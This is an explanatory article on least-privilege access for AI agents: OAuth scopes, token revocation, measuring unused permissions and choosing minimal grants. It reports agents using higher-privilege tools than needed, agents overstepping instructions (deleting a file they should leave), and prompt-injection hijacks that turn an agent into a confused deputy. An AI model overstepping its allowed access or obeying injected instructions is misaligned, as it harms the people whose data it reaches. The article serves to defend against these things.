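# Narrowing and revoking an AI agent's access tokens after deployment, and the limits of doing so

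## How agents receive access, and why they hold more than they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and the surrounding software carries them out, such as reading a mailbox, updating a customer record or saving a file. Each action uses a system that someone owns, and the agent gains access by presenting an access token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. A token's scopes are the named permissions attached to it, such as permission to read mail. Whoever deploys the agent usually picks the scopes once, before the agent has done any work, and tends to make them broad. An operator can correct this later by narrowing or revoking access. Narrowing replaces the agent's permissions with a smaller set while the agent stays in service. Revocation declares a token, or the approval behind it, invalid before it expires. How well either works depends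 on how tokens are issued and how servers check them.

A hypothetical support agent at a mid-sized company answers customers' tickets. It can make 10 calls a second and holds six scopes: tickets.read, tickets.write, mail.read, mail.send, files.read and files.write.

### One call, from grant to refresh

Google, Microsoft and many other providers issue tokens under the OAuth 2.0 standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how, before OAuth, users gave an outside application access to their data by sharing their password. The application could then do everything the user could. The user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

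OAuth uses a separate authorization server to record approvals and to issue, refresh and revoke tokens. Resource servers hold the data. In the example, these are the ticket system, the mail system and the file store.

On Monday morning the head of support signs in to the authorization server, sees the six scopes and approves them. The server stores a grant, the standing record that this agent may have these scopes, and sends back a code. The agent's software presents the code with proof of its identity and gets an access token that lasts, say, an hour and a refresh token that lasts much longer.

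At five past nine a customer writes in about a wrong invoice. The model produces a request to read the ticket, and the software around it attaches the access token and sends the call to the ticket system. The ticket system checks that the token is valid and carries tickets.read, then returns the ticket. At ten o'clock the access token expires, and the next call returns an error. The agent's software then sends its refresh token, which it never shows to a resource server, to the authorization server and receives a new access token without anyone having to approve it. This cycle can repeat for months after the one approval on Monday morning. Under Hardt's rules a refreshed token can carry only the same scopes or fewer, so each refresh is a chance to reduce the agent's authority.

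Where the token sits in an agent affects whether the model can leak it. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from a company that sells identity software, recommends that the model only propose calls, while separate software fetches the credentials and makes the calls. The model then cannot leak a token, because it never receives one. The guide concedes that many real systems instead put keys in tool wrappers or configuration files.

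### Acting for a user, or in its own right

The agent in the example has a delegated permission, which lets it act with the head of support's authority and reach nothing that she cannot. An application permission instead gives the software its own access, without a signed-in user. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Permissions*, a study of third-party applications for Microsoft 365, that application permissions typically need an administrator's consent and can give access to an entire organisation's data.

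The same scope name can therefore grant very different access. For example, mail.read gives access to one person's mail as a delegated permission, but may give access to every mailbox in the company as an application permission. The footprint of a set of scopes, meaning all the operations it allows, depends as much on the kind of permission as on the scope names. A staff holiday planner that Longo and colleagues examined had write access to calendars as an application permission, so it could alter any event in any employee's calendar. Microsoft also offers a much narrower kind of permission, which limits an application to a particular team or chat, but few applications in the study used it.

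An agent that acts on its own behalf gets tokens by authenticating with its own secret or key. It can authenticate again whenever a token expires, so it doesn't need a refresh token or a person's approval.

Many teams deploy agents without settling which arrangement they are using. Microsoft's guidance on agent identity describes teams that cannot clearly say whether their agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. Teams tend to discover this gap during an incident, when they can see from the logs which tool ran but cannot establish who authorised it.

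### Two ways of checking a token

When the ticket system receives a token, it can check it without contacting anyone. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised a format for this: a signed document that carries the name of the issuer, the resource server it is meant for, the user or application it represents, an expiry time and, normally, the scopes. The resource server

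- compares the issuer's name with the one it expects,
- confirms that it is itself the intended recipient,
- verifies the signature with the authorization server's published key,
- compares the expiry time with the clock, allowing a few minutes' leeway at most.

If everything matches and the scopes cover the request, the resource server accepts the call without contacting the authorization server. Bertocci notes that many commercial products had adopted this approach before any standard existed, particularly where different organisations run the two servers.

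The other method is introspection, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). The resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether it is active. If it is, the reply may also include the token's scopes, client and expiry time. If it isn't, the reply should be only "false", without a reason, to avoid revealing the authorization server's internal state. Each check requires a round trip, so at 10 calls a second the support agent alone would generate 10 queries a second. Resource servers may therefore cache the replies, but Richer warns that a revoked token can still be accepted until a cached "active" reply expires. Operators of highly sensitive systems can turn caching off and accept the extra traffic.

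A resource server that checks tokens locally will accept a token until it expires, even if an administrator has already withdrawn the grant, because the signature still verifies. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two ways to address this for self-contained tokens. The authorization server can notify resource servers through a back channel, for which no standard existed at the time, or it can issue short-lived tokens that must be refreshed often.

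If the scopes are stored inside the signed token, cutting the grant from six scopes to three does not change an access token already issued with six. An agent making 10 calls a second could make up to 36,000 calls with the old scopes before a one-hour token expires.

The issuer sets a token's lifetime, and the format does not require it to be short. The sample token in Bertocci's specification expires 245 days after issue, while the one in Richer's expires after 100 minutes. Neither lifetime is a recommendation, but an operator who has never looked up the lifetime of their own agent's token does not know which of the two it is closer to.

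### Why the scopes exceed the job

The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. Its classic statement is in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle limits damage, because a permission that a program does not hold cannot contribute to an accident or an attack. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should decide whether an agent is authorized each time it invokes a tool, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

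The support agent's files.write scope is excess if its job never involves changing a file, however well the agent behaves. Judging that requires knowing what the job involves. A reviewer can read a conventional program's calls in its code, but an agent given the same request and the same data twice may choose two different sequences of calls, as Auth0's guide points out. The deployer therefore has to guess which scopes the agent will need. A missing scope causes a visible failure and a complaint in the first week, while a surplus scope goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

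Agents also gain access as their jobs grow. In an illustration from Microsoft, which gives no figures on how often this happens, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds as well as report them, so it grants write access more widely than the new task needs, and the excess is rarely removed.

Even a careful deployer often has no suitable scope to pick. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) gives the example of a travel feature that needs the itineraries in flight confirmation emails. It has to request access to all of the user's mail, because Gmail's interface offers no narrower option that fits. Auth0's guide describes a support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds. The only billing scope available lets it refund any amount, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription, so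 a request for a $10,000 refund would go through. Providers have reasons for not making scopes much narrower. Li and colleagues note that it is hard to serve every application's needs and to change an interface that existing software relies on, and Auth0 acknowledges that writing every business limit into a scope would create far too many scopes. Microsoft 365 already has more than 300 distinct permissions.

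A user or administrator also approves an agent's access only once, at installation, and the approval stands. According to Li and colleagues, most providers end an application's access only after it has left the user's data untouched for six months, and a few never end it. An agent that checks a mailbox every few minutes will never reach that limit, even if no one reads its output anymore.

Most applications do not need this kind of standing access. Li and colleagues sorted 62 of them by when they needed data: 7 needed it only at installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. In a wider search, fewer than 3% of the applications needed access at times set by neither the user nor a schedule, typically because another person's action triggered the work. The support agent seems to belong to this small group, since it has to act whenever a customer writes. It therefore has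 a better reason than most applications to hold standing access, but that reason does not justify holding six scopes.

### How much excess researchers have found

The best available numbers concern ordinary third-party applications, which get their access through the same machinery as agents.

Li and colleagues manually installed 62 applications from Google's Workspace marketplace, mixing popular and obscure ones from every category and stopping when ten in a row had revealed no new interface or type of data. They found that 50 of the 62 (81%) requested more access than they appeared to need. They had no source code, so they inferred need from the descriptions of the applications' features, and they examined 11 of the applications more closely while these were running. Two of the researchers labelled each case independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The figure is probably a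 fair estimate for those 62 applications, but it does not give a rate for the whole marketplace, because the researchers chose them for variety. It also counts as excess any access beyond the particular folders or messages that an application needs, even where the provider offers no narrower scope. A good part of the 81% is therefore due to coarse scopes, and an operator could not remove that part by choosing better from the existing list.

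Longo and colleagues crawled more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 applications but could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Each of these requested between 1 and 32 permissions. The researchers grouped them into 24 topics based on their descriptions, then used three anomaly-detection methods to find applications whose permissions differed from those of others in the same topic. Of the 1,069 applications, 139 (13%) were flagged by all three methods.

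The 13% figure counts applications with unusual permissions, which are not always excessive. An application can stand out because it requests too little, as one tool for making organisation charts did, or because it is unusually careful. The methods flagged two products for using narrow, team-level permissions that hardly any others used. The researchers inspected eight flagged applications by hand and report that the unusual permissions looked excessive or hard to justify in six of them. Their case notes support a lower count: four were clearly excessive, one had too few permissions, two were unusually careful, and one had broad access that the researchers thought its function could justify. The method also misses any excess that a whole group shares. Two notification tools could read Teams conversations for no evident reason, but were not flagged because many other notification tools could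 do the same. The true share of over-privileged applications could therefore be higher or lower than 13%. The 13% figure does not conflict with the 81%, which measures something else.

Both studies compare applications' permissions with their descriptions, but neither recorded at any scale which permissions the applications used. An operator can use their own agent's logs to compare the permissions it holds with those it uses.

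There is much less evidence about agents specifically. Token Security, a company that sells identity security for AI agents, says that 65.4% of agentic chatbots have never been used since their creation, though their credentials remain live, and that 51% of the external actions of such chatbots rely on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an interview with the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, reports both figures but gives neither the sample nor the method. The figures also call for caution because they come from a vendor that is paid to solve the problem they describe. The underlying pattern is still believable. If it is even roughly right, many agentic chatbots need no access at all, and their owners could switch it off without losing anything. Hard-coded keys are harder to deal with. A key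 pasted into a configuration file often has no expiry date or refresh cycle, so there is no hourly refresh at which to narrow the agent's authority.

Existing measurements don't establish whether agents hold more surplus access than ordinary applications. Agents probably hold at least as much, because all the causes of surplus apply to them and their tasks are less predictable.

### Three dangers behind the same token

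Surplus scopes do harm only when someone or something uses them, and this can come about in ways that call for different responses.

A stolen credential is a copy of a token or key held by someone other than the agent. Auth0's guide lists the agent's process, logs and memory as places where a credential can leak. A thief with a copy of the support agent's access token can call the mail system and the file store from their own machine until the token expires or the resource servers stop accepting it. Any limits the operator placed on the agent through its prompt or behaviour do not affect the thief. A copied refresh token is worse if the thief can also pass the authorization server's check on the client's identity, because they can use it to get new access tokens.

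A hijacked agent is the agent's own running process, steered by hostile input while it still holds valid credentials. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads for its work (a ticket, an email, a web page) contains instructions that the model follows. The attacker steals no credentials. Surapani and colleagues treat this as an authorization failure, a version of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Apelblat gives an example from customer support. A message asks for an urgent password reset on an administrator's account. One agent extracts the account number and passes the task to another, which has permission to reset any account, and nothing checks whether the sender has a right to that one. Every call carries a valid token and stays within its scopes. Replacing the tokens with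 new ones that have the same scopes would not help, because the hijacked process would receive them.

The remaining danger is that an agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker's involvement, because the instructions were vague, the model misread the situation, or it took a further step that seemed helpful. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that automates a repair and deletes something it should have left alone. The support agent might set out to clear duplicate attachments and, because it holds files.write, delete the only signed copy of a contract. An operator watching for leaked tokens or suspicious messages would not catch this, since there are none. If the agent had never held files.write, the file store would have refused the deletion.

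## Measuring which scopes an agent uses and needs

Before narrowing the support agent's access, its operator has to find out which of the six scopes the work requires. A record of the agent's calls shows which scopes it has used, but not whether it could have done the same work with less access. To find that out, the operator has to remove access in a test and see what fails.

### From calls to a list of unused scopes

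The measurement takes four steps:

1. Log every call with the agent's identity, the operation, the object, the time and the outcome.
2. Map each call to the scopes that could have authorised it.
3. List the scopes that no successful call needed during the observation period.
4. Test the proposed cut in a mode that logs but does not block.

The log should come from the resource server or from a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that accepts or refuses each call. The agent's own log is less reliable because a bug or a hijacked process can leave calls out, and a model can report a call that never took place. It also misses calls that a thief makes from another machine with a stolen credential. The resource server receives every call made with the token, whoever makes it. A gateway receives only the traffic that passes through it, so an operator who logs there should confirm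 that the agent has no direct route to the mail system or the file store.

When the agent has a delegated permission, the mail system may record its calls under the head of support's name, mixed with her own, unless the log also keeps the application's identifier. If two agents share an application registration, the log merges their calls, and the operator cannot tell from it which agent used which permissions.

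To fill in the scopes for step 2, the operator needs a table that links operations to scopes, which providers usually publish with their interfaces. The token lists every scope the agent holds, so copying that list into the log would mark all six as used on every call. If either of two scopes would permit a call, as when tickets.write also permits reading, the log should note both. Refused calls belong in a separate list, because an attempt does not show that the operation is part of the agent's job.

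Suppose that 30 days of logs contain no call that needed files.write. In step 4, the gateway compares each live call with the remaining five scopes, lets it through, and records the calls it would have refused. The operator can't run this test by issuing a narrower token, since the file store would refuse any call that needs files.write. A recorded call might reveal a mistake in the mapping. For example, attaching a document to a reply might save a copy in the file store, when the operator had counted the whole operation under mail.send. The call might also come from a kind of ticket that didn't arrive in the first 30 days. Customers notice nothing during the test, but the agent keeps its excess access until the test ends.

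### What the cloud platforms report

Netflix automated this kind of cut with Repokid, an open-source tool released in 2017 for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Applications at Netflix started with a broad default set of permissions, and Repokid later removed the ones that AWS's usage data showed as unused. At the time, that data showed only when an application had last used a service, such as file storage, and not whether it had read or deleted files.

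Matthew Sanders and Chuan Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, treated the choice of permissions as a prediction problem. They built policies from one period of AWS audit logs and scored them against a later period. A policy could err by granting a permission that nobody later used or by withholding one that somebody needed. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, so an operator has to decide how many failed tasks to accept for a given reduction in access.

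AWS now gives administrators "last accessed information" about each identity. For whole services it goes back at least 400 days, and new activity appears in the console within four hours. Tracking of individual actions began later, in April 2020 for the S3 storage service and in May 2023 for most others. The records have several blind spots:

- Action records cover management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, and omit all "data plane" events, the operations on the stored data itself. If the support agent kept its files on AWS, the records would show that it had used the storage service but not whether it had read files or written them.
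- Service records include attempts that AWS refused, so an entry doesn't prove that the access worked.
- AWS does not track iam:PassRole, which lets its holder assign a role to a service. Its absence from the records is therefore no evidence that nobody uses it.
- The reports leave out access that comes from other kinds of policy, such as those attached to the resource instead of the identity.

AWS names CloudTrail, its log of API calls, as the authoritative source on which calls took place and whether they succeeded.

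Two other AWS tools use these records to report unused permissions. AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* describes one that lets the administrator set a window of 1 to 365 days. It evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole window, so a 90-day window produces no findings for an agent deployed last month. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes the other, which has a fixed 90-day window and can propose a reduced policy that keeps only the permissions in use. It re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours and automatically closes a finding when somebody uses the permission. If a hijacked agent used a dormant permission for the first time, that use would therefore clear the warning that the permission was unnecessary.

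Google's service compares the permissions an identity holds with those it has used, over a period of up to 90 days. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, it normally requires the full 90 days of data, but an administrator can lower the minimum to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project, with some loss of accuracy. The service also counts a permission as used when a program merely checks whether it has that permission, though an operator might not. Some agent software may run such checks at start-up, which would make every permission it checks look active.

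Google also keeps some unused permissions. A machine-learning model identifies permissions that other customers tend to use together, and retains those that the identity will probably need. This breaks fewer applications, but it bases an agent's access partly on other customers' usage. If the administrator accepts a ready-made role as the replacement, that role may include many unused permissions. The service skips roles granted under a condition and access granted outside Google's central permission system. It never applies a recommendation automatically, and Google Cloud does not guarantee that applying one will preserve needed access.

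Microsoft retired its comparable product for several clouds, Entra Permissions Management, in October 2025. The app governance feature in its Defender software flags unused permissions held by applications that access mail and files in Microsoft 365. This is closer to the support agent's situation than Amazon's or Google's tools, which mainly cover cloud infrastructure. An operator whose ticket system comes from a smaller vendor will probably have to build a record of the permissions the agent uses from that vendor's logs or from a gateway.

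### How long to watch

A scope can go unused for a month and still be necessary. Suppose the support agent needs files.write on average once in 90 days, when a customer disputes a contract and the agent has to file a corrected copy. If such disputes arrive at random, the probability of seeing none in an observation window of length w is e^(−w/m), where m is the average gap between them. For a 30-day window this is about 72%, so the operator would probably see no use and cut a scope that the job requires. The probability falls to 37% for a 90-day window and 5% for a 270-day window, so a useful rule is to observe for three times the average gap between occurrences of the rarest use that matters.

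Cloud platforms differ widely in the length of the window they offer for detecting unused permissions. Huawei Cloud has the shortest, capped at seven days even if the administrator requests a longer one, according to *Creating an Unused Access Analyzer*.

| Tool and window | Chance of missing a scope needed once in 90 days on average |
|---|---|
| Huawei Cloud analyser, maximum of 7 days | 93% |
| Google Cloud recommender, lowest minimum of 30 days | 72% |
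| Google Cloud recommender, maximum of 90 days | 37% |
| AWS Security Hub, fixed at 90 days | 37% |
| AWS analyser, maximum of 365 days | 2% |
| AWS last accessed information for services, 400 days | 1% |

The risk also grows with the number of rarely used scopes. If two scopes are each used once every 90 days on average, and their uses are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them goes unused during a 90-day window.

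Much business activity follows the calendar rather than occurring at random. A task that runs once a year on a fixed date falls outside a 90-day window about three times in four, but a 365-day window always includes it. An operator can often find such tasks faster by asking the finance team what happens at year end than by waiting for them to appear in the log.

For a busy agent, counting tasks can be more informative than counting days. If the agent has completed 300 tasks without using a scope, and future tasks resemble those 300, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of tasks need it. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 for p, and is close to 3 divided by the number of tasks. Even 1% may be too many, since at 50 tickets a day it would mean a failure every other day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks that don't use the scope. The bound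 also doesn't apply if all the tasks came from a quiet month, because they wouldn't resemble future ones.

Very long observation windows also have drawbacks. The agent keeps its surplus scopes while the operator waits, and a 400-day record still includes scope use from a feature that the team abandoned a year ago. An operator who can restore a mistakenly removed scope within minutes can use a shorter window than one who needs a week and three approvals.

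### Why use is not need

An agent can use a scope it doesn't need. The support agent might search the head of support's mailbox for an order number that also appears in the ticket. The log would then show regular use of mail.read, although the agent could have answered every customer without it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models choose more powerful tools than they need. Its 544 scenarios covered eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gave the model a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, any of which could complete the task. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful cases. The researchers let each model act for up to five turns and made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary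 faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors.

Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried lower-privilege one was still available. The rates ranged from under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. These rates overstate how often models start with a higher-privilege tool, because they include cases where a model switched to one only after a lower-privilege tool had failed. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool in 13 more and after trying two in another 35. Many human engineers would also try something else after two connection errors. The tools were simulated, and several of the models already have successors.

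In a usage log, an agent's switches between tools matter more than its first choice of tool. If a ticket system has an outage during the observation period, the agent may work around it with a broader tool, and the log will show it using the broader scope. The operator can look for this by checking whether each use of a broad scope came shortly after a failed call to a narrower one.

Instructions and ordinary safety training do not reliably stop agents from using more powerful tools than they need. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before switching. This helped, but less once calls began to fail. Training agents to refuse harmful requests had mixed effects. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically on tool choice worked better, lowering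 Qwen3-8B's rate of over-powerful tool use from 64.9% to 27%. At that rate, a log of the agent's tool use would still contain many unnecessary uses.

### Taking tools away to see what breaks

The log-only test can't settle whether a use was necessary. It records that the gateway would have refused a call, but the agent never experiences the refusal and so never looks for another way. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, remove the tool instead and measure whether the agent still completes the task. They define a tool's necessity for a task as the difference between two probabilities:

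necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

The agent's other tools stay the same with or without the tool being tested. The researchers estimate the probabilities of success in a sandbox, a test copy of the environment that they reset before each run. Because they decide which tools are available, a difference in success comes from removing the tool rather than from the kind of tasks in which the agent happened to use it.

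One of their cases is an operations assistant with 47 tools, asked to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded 93% of the time with all its tools, 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and 8% without the tool for creating bug reports. It had used a command-line terminal to search the logs in 31% of its runs, so a usage count would have kept the terminal, one of the most dangerous tools in the set because it can run almost any command. Removing the terminal made no measurable difference, because the assistant read copies of the logs through the cloud file tool instead.

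Trying every combination of 47 tools would take more than 100 trillion trials. PRISM instead runs 512 trials for each of three public benchmarks and trains a model to predict success for the combinations it has not tried. It chooses trials where the prediction is most uncertain, where dangerous tools are present and where few tools remain. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a small set of tools. A separate component assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description, before the agent calls any tools.

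Across 325 tasks and 160 tools, agents with the reduced tool sets succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for agents with full access. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a small real loss. The average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9. Luo and colleagues also ran 486 prompt-injection attacks from one of the benchmarks. The attacks led to at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access and in 6.1% with the reduced sets. Most of the attacks that still succeeded occurred where the task itself required write permission, so cutting access enough to prevent them would also have stopped the agent from doing the task.

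PRISM's headline accuracy in predicting whether a task will still succeed, 88.7%, applies when it removes only one or two tools. Accuracy falls to 81.4% when only 20% to 40% of the tools remain, which is much closer to the cuts it recommends. Predictions based on call frequency were far less accurate on the same tests, at 66.8% and 55.4%. The second figure is not much better than a coin toss, which is a strong argument against making deep cuts from a usage log alone.

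These results come from simulations with a narrower range of tool outputs than real systems produce, so Luo and colleagues warn that their estimates may be optimistic. They also assume that the mix of tasks stays stable. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Newer models may find substitutes for a missing tool more easily and so need fewer tools than these results suggest, but nobody has shown this.

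The support agent's operator could run a simpler version without training a prediction model. The operator would need a test copy of the ticket system, mailbox and file store, and perhaps 50 past tickets with known good answers. Running the agent on every ticket once with full access and once with each of the six scopes removed would take 350 runs. But removing one scope at a time misses cases where one scope can substitute for another. If the order number is in both the mailbox and the file store, the agent succeeds when only mail.read or only files.read is removed, so both look unnecessary, but it fails when both are removed. Six scopes have only 64 combinations, so the operator could test them all in 3,200 runs and then decide which of the passing combinations to use.

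### Learning a policy from traces, and the risk of learning an attack

A usage log can support finer limits than scopes allow. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's behavior during a trial period and derives rules from it. The rules limit the order of tool calls, the form of their inputs, and quantities such as processing time and hours of operation. After the trial, the system checks each call against these rules and raises an alert or stops the agent when a call breaks them.

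Abaev and colleagues tested two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they used 60 ordinary requests to learn the rules, then tested with 40 more ordinary requests and 10 malicious or misleading ones. The system caught 18 of the 20 bad requests. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Some of the bad requests were also easy to spot, such as those with a malformed email address or a year in the future.

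The system also wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary requests (10%). It flagged another 6 that failed because the model made something up, such as the name of a nonexistent file. The researchers count these 6 separately, which is reasonable for judging the rules, but users would have seen 14 of the 80 requests fail. Four of the 8 wrong rejections (5% of all ordinary requests) involved legitimate sequences of calls that had not appeared during learning. That rate fits the arithmetic for observation windows, since 60 runs can rule out only patterns that occur in more than about 5% of tasks.

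Someone also has to read the learned rules before relying on them. Rules learned from 10 requests accepted any text. The paper's sample rule for reading files, which came from the full process, is meant to confine the research assistant to text files in two folders. As printed, it also accepts nearly any text file whose path has no spaces.

AgentGuardian builds its record mainly from the language model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, rather than from the logs of the systems the agent calls. This makes the tool easy to add to existing agents, but its record has the weaknesses of any log that comes from the agent.

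A more serious problem is that hostile activity during the learning period is learned as normal. Abaev and colleagues assume the period is free of attacks and do not test what happens when it isn't. A simple list of used scopes can have the same problem. If an injected instruction in a ticket makes the support agent copy customer files into a shared folder during the month of observation, the log records files.write as used, and the operator keeps the scope that the attack depends on.

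The researchers suggest discarding rare behaviour or having IT staff review it. Discarding it automatically is risky, because the agent may need a scope only once in 90 days, while an attacker can pass any minimum count by repeating an action often enough. Review is safer because a person can trace the calls for each rarely used scope back to the ticket that prompted them and check whether the customer's request justified them. The operator can also start with invented tickets in a closed test environment, where no outsider can plant instructions, although these won't cover everything that real customers ask for.

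*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a second model learns which files and other resources the agent may reach, and the system is designed to protect that model from manipulation. The model learns mainly from what the user has typed and which permissions the user has granted before. It does not read the web pages and documents that the agent works on, so instructions hidden in them cannot directly teach it that an attack is normal. An attacker may still control the agent that requests access, so the system removes misleading content, such as suggestive file names, from the requests before passing them to the model. A further check reads the requested content, but it cannot grant access by itself.

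The design depends on the user making safe decisions. Rathee and colleagues observe that users rarely revoke permissions they granted under a deadline, and that people who face repeated requests examine them less carefully. A model that learns from past approvals could therefore learn from careless approvals as well as necessary ones. The design also suits the support agent less well than a coding agent, because most of the text that defines the support agent's work comes from customers, whom the operator has no reason to trust.

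## Choosing the smallest sufficient set of scopes

Measurement gives the operator a list of the operations the support agent's work requires. Providers rarely offer permission for one operation at a time, so the operator has to find a set of scopes that covers the list and allows as little else as possible. Several sets may qualify, and sometimes no single set is the smallest.

### Sufficient and minimal grants

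Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives exact definitions, which start from a table showing the operations that each scope authorises. If M(s) is the set of operations that scope s authorises, the footprint of a grant F combines those sets for all its scopes:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. A grant is sufficient for the task when its footprint includes every operation in the task (T ⊆ A(F)). A sufficient grant is minimal when no other sufficient grant has a footprint that is a strict subset of its own.

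The definition compares footprints because a shorter list of scopes doesn't always permit fewer operations. For example, if tickets.write also permits reading tickets, dropping tickets.read would cut the support agent's list from six scopes to five, but the agent could still perform all the same operations.

To find the minimal grants, the operator lists every scope that authorises each operation in the task, making a separate list for each operation. A sufficient grant must contain at least one scope from each list. Mathematicians call such a selection a hitting set.

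Take a task that consists of operations 1 and 2, and a provider that offers three scopes:

| Scope | Operations it authorises |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 7 |

Either scope A or scope B allows operation 1, and either B or C allows operation 2. B alone allows both operations, and a grant without B needs both A and C. So {B} and {A, C} are the only sufficient grants from which the operator cannot drop a scope without losing one of the two operations. The footprint of {B} is operations 1, 2, 5 and 6, and that of {A, C} is operations 1, 2, 4 and 7. Neither footprint contains the other, so both grants are minimal.

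In general, the operator must also discard any candidate whose footprint strictly contains another's. For example, if mail.read and a broader scope for full mailbox access both allow reading, either one alone covers that operation, but the operator discards the broader scope because its footprint contains the narrower one's. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional scope, but the tasks in the study had few enough alternatives that Xu could find every minimal grant for each task.

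A similar choice arises for the support agent when an order number is in both the mailbox and the file store. Either mail.read or files.read would let the agent find it, but mail.read also exposes the head of support's correspondence, and files.read also exposes customers' contracts. This choice exists because the agent can look up the same fact in two places, whereas in the example with A, B and C there is more than one possible set of scopes even when the operations are fixed.

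### How often there is no single minimum

Xu looked for cases where more than one minimal set of scopes would suffice, using the authorisation tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. The tables cover 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, and 23,852 methods across 517 Google interfaces. Among the Google methods that require a scope, 46% accept more than one, and one method accepts any of 73 scopes.

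The tables don't list tasks, so Xu generated the tasks. A Google task consists of all the methods of one resource that has 2 to 25 methods. A Graph task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints (the addresses that accept calls) whose paths share the same first two parts.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, delegated permissions for work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
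| Microsoft Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, delegated permissions for personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The 33.3% represents only 8 tasks, so it adds little to the two figures above it. Google's rate is much lower because its scopes divide each service more finely.

The percentages describe the published tables under one reasonable way of grouping operations, not the observed behavior of an agent performing these tasks. An agent with a different mix of work could meet the problem much more or less often. The tables also show only which operations a scope allows, not which mailboxes or folders it reaches. Including these would make more pairs of grants impossible to rank, so the figures are too low in this respect.

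Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they reach. To list and create OAuth permission grants through Microsoft Graph, an application can hold either Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11. Both are minimal because the narrower permission reaches at least one endpoint that the broader one does not. For editing a message in a Teams channel, the competing grants reach 6 and 265 operations. The typical gap is smaller. Across the distinct sets of competing minimal grants, the widest reaches a median of 2.0 times as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and 3.6 times as many for delegated work permissions on Graph.

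Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the level often doesn't help in choosing between permissions. The 355-endpoint permission and the 11-endpoint one are both level 4. Both permissions have the same level in 67.4% of competing pairs among delegated work permissions and in 74.4% among application permissions. The same is true of about 61% of pairs in which one footprint does contain the other, so much of the problem is that four levels are too few to separate hundreds of permissions.

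### Four ways to count risk

When neither footprint contains the other, which grant is smaller depends on what the operator counts. Xu scored each grant on four measures:

- the number of operations it authorises,
- the number of those operations that change something,
- the number of separate services it reaches,
- whether it reaches any administrative function.

Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the 150 competing pairs on Google. On Graph, the figures were 23.4% for delegated work permissions and 15.7% for application permissions.

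For example, either the bigquery scope or cloud-platform.read-only is enough to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The bigquery scope authorises about half as many operations and reaches 10 services rather than 27, but it authorises more than twice as many operations that change something. Managing application registrations in Microsoft Graph involves a similar choice.

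| Task and grant | Operations | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|
| BigQuery metadata: bigquery | 286 | 144 |
| BigQuery metadata: cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 |
| App registrations: Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
| App registrations: AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

A scope called "read-only" should not change anything, so the 61 probably includes some misclassified reads. Xu inferred the effect of each operation from its name and the type of web request it uses, after excluding calls that look like reads.

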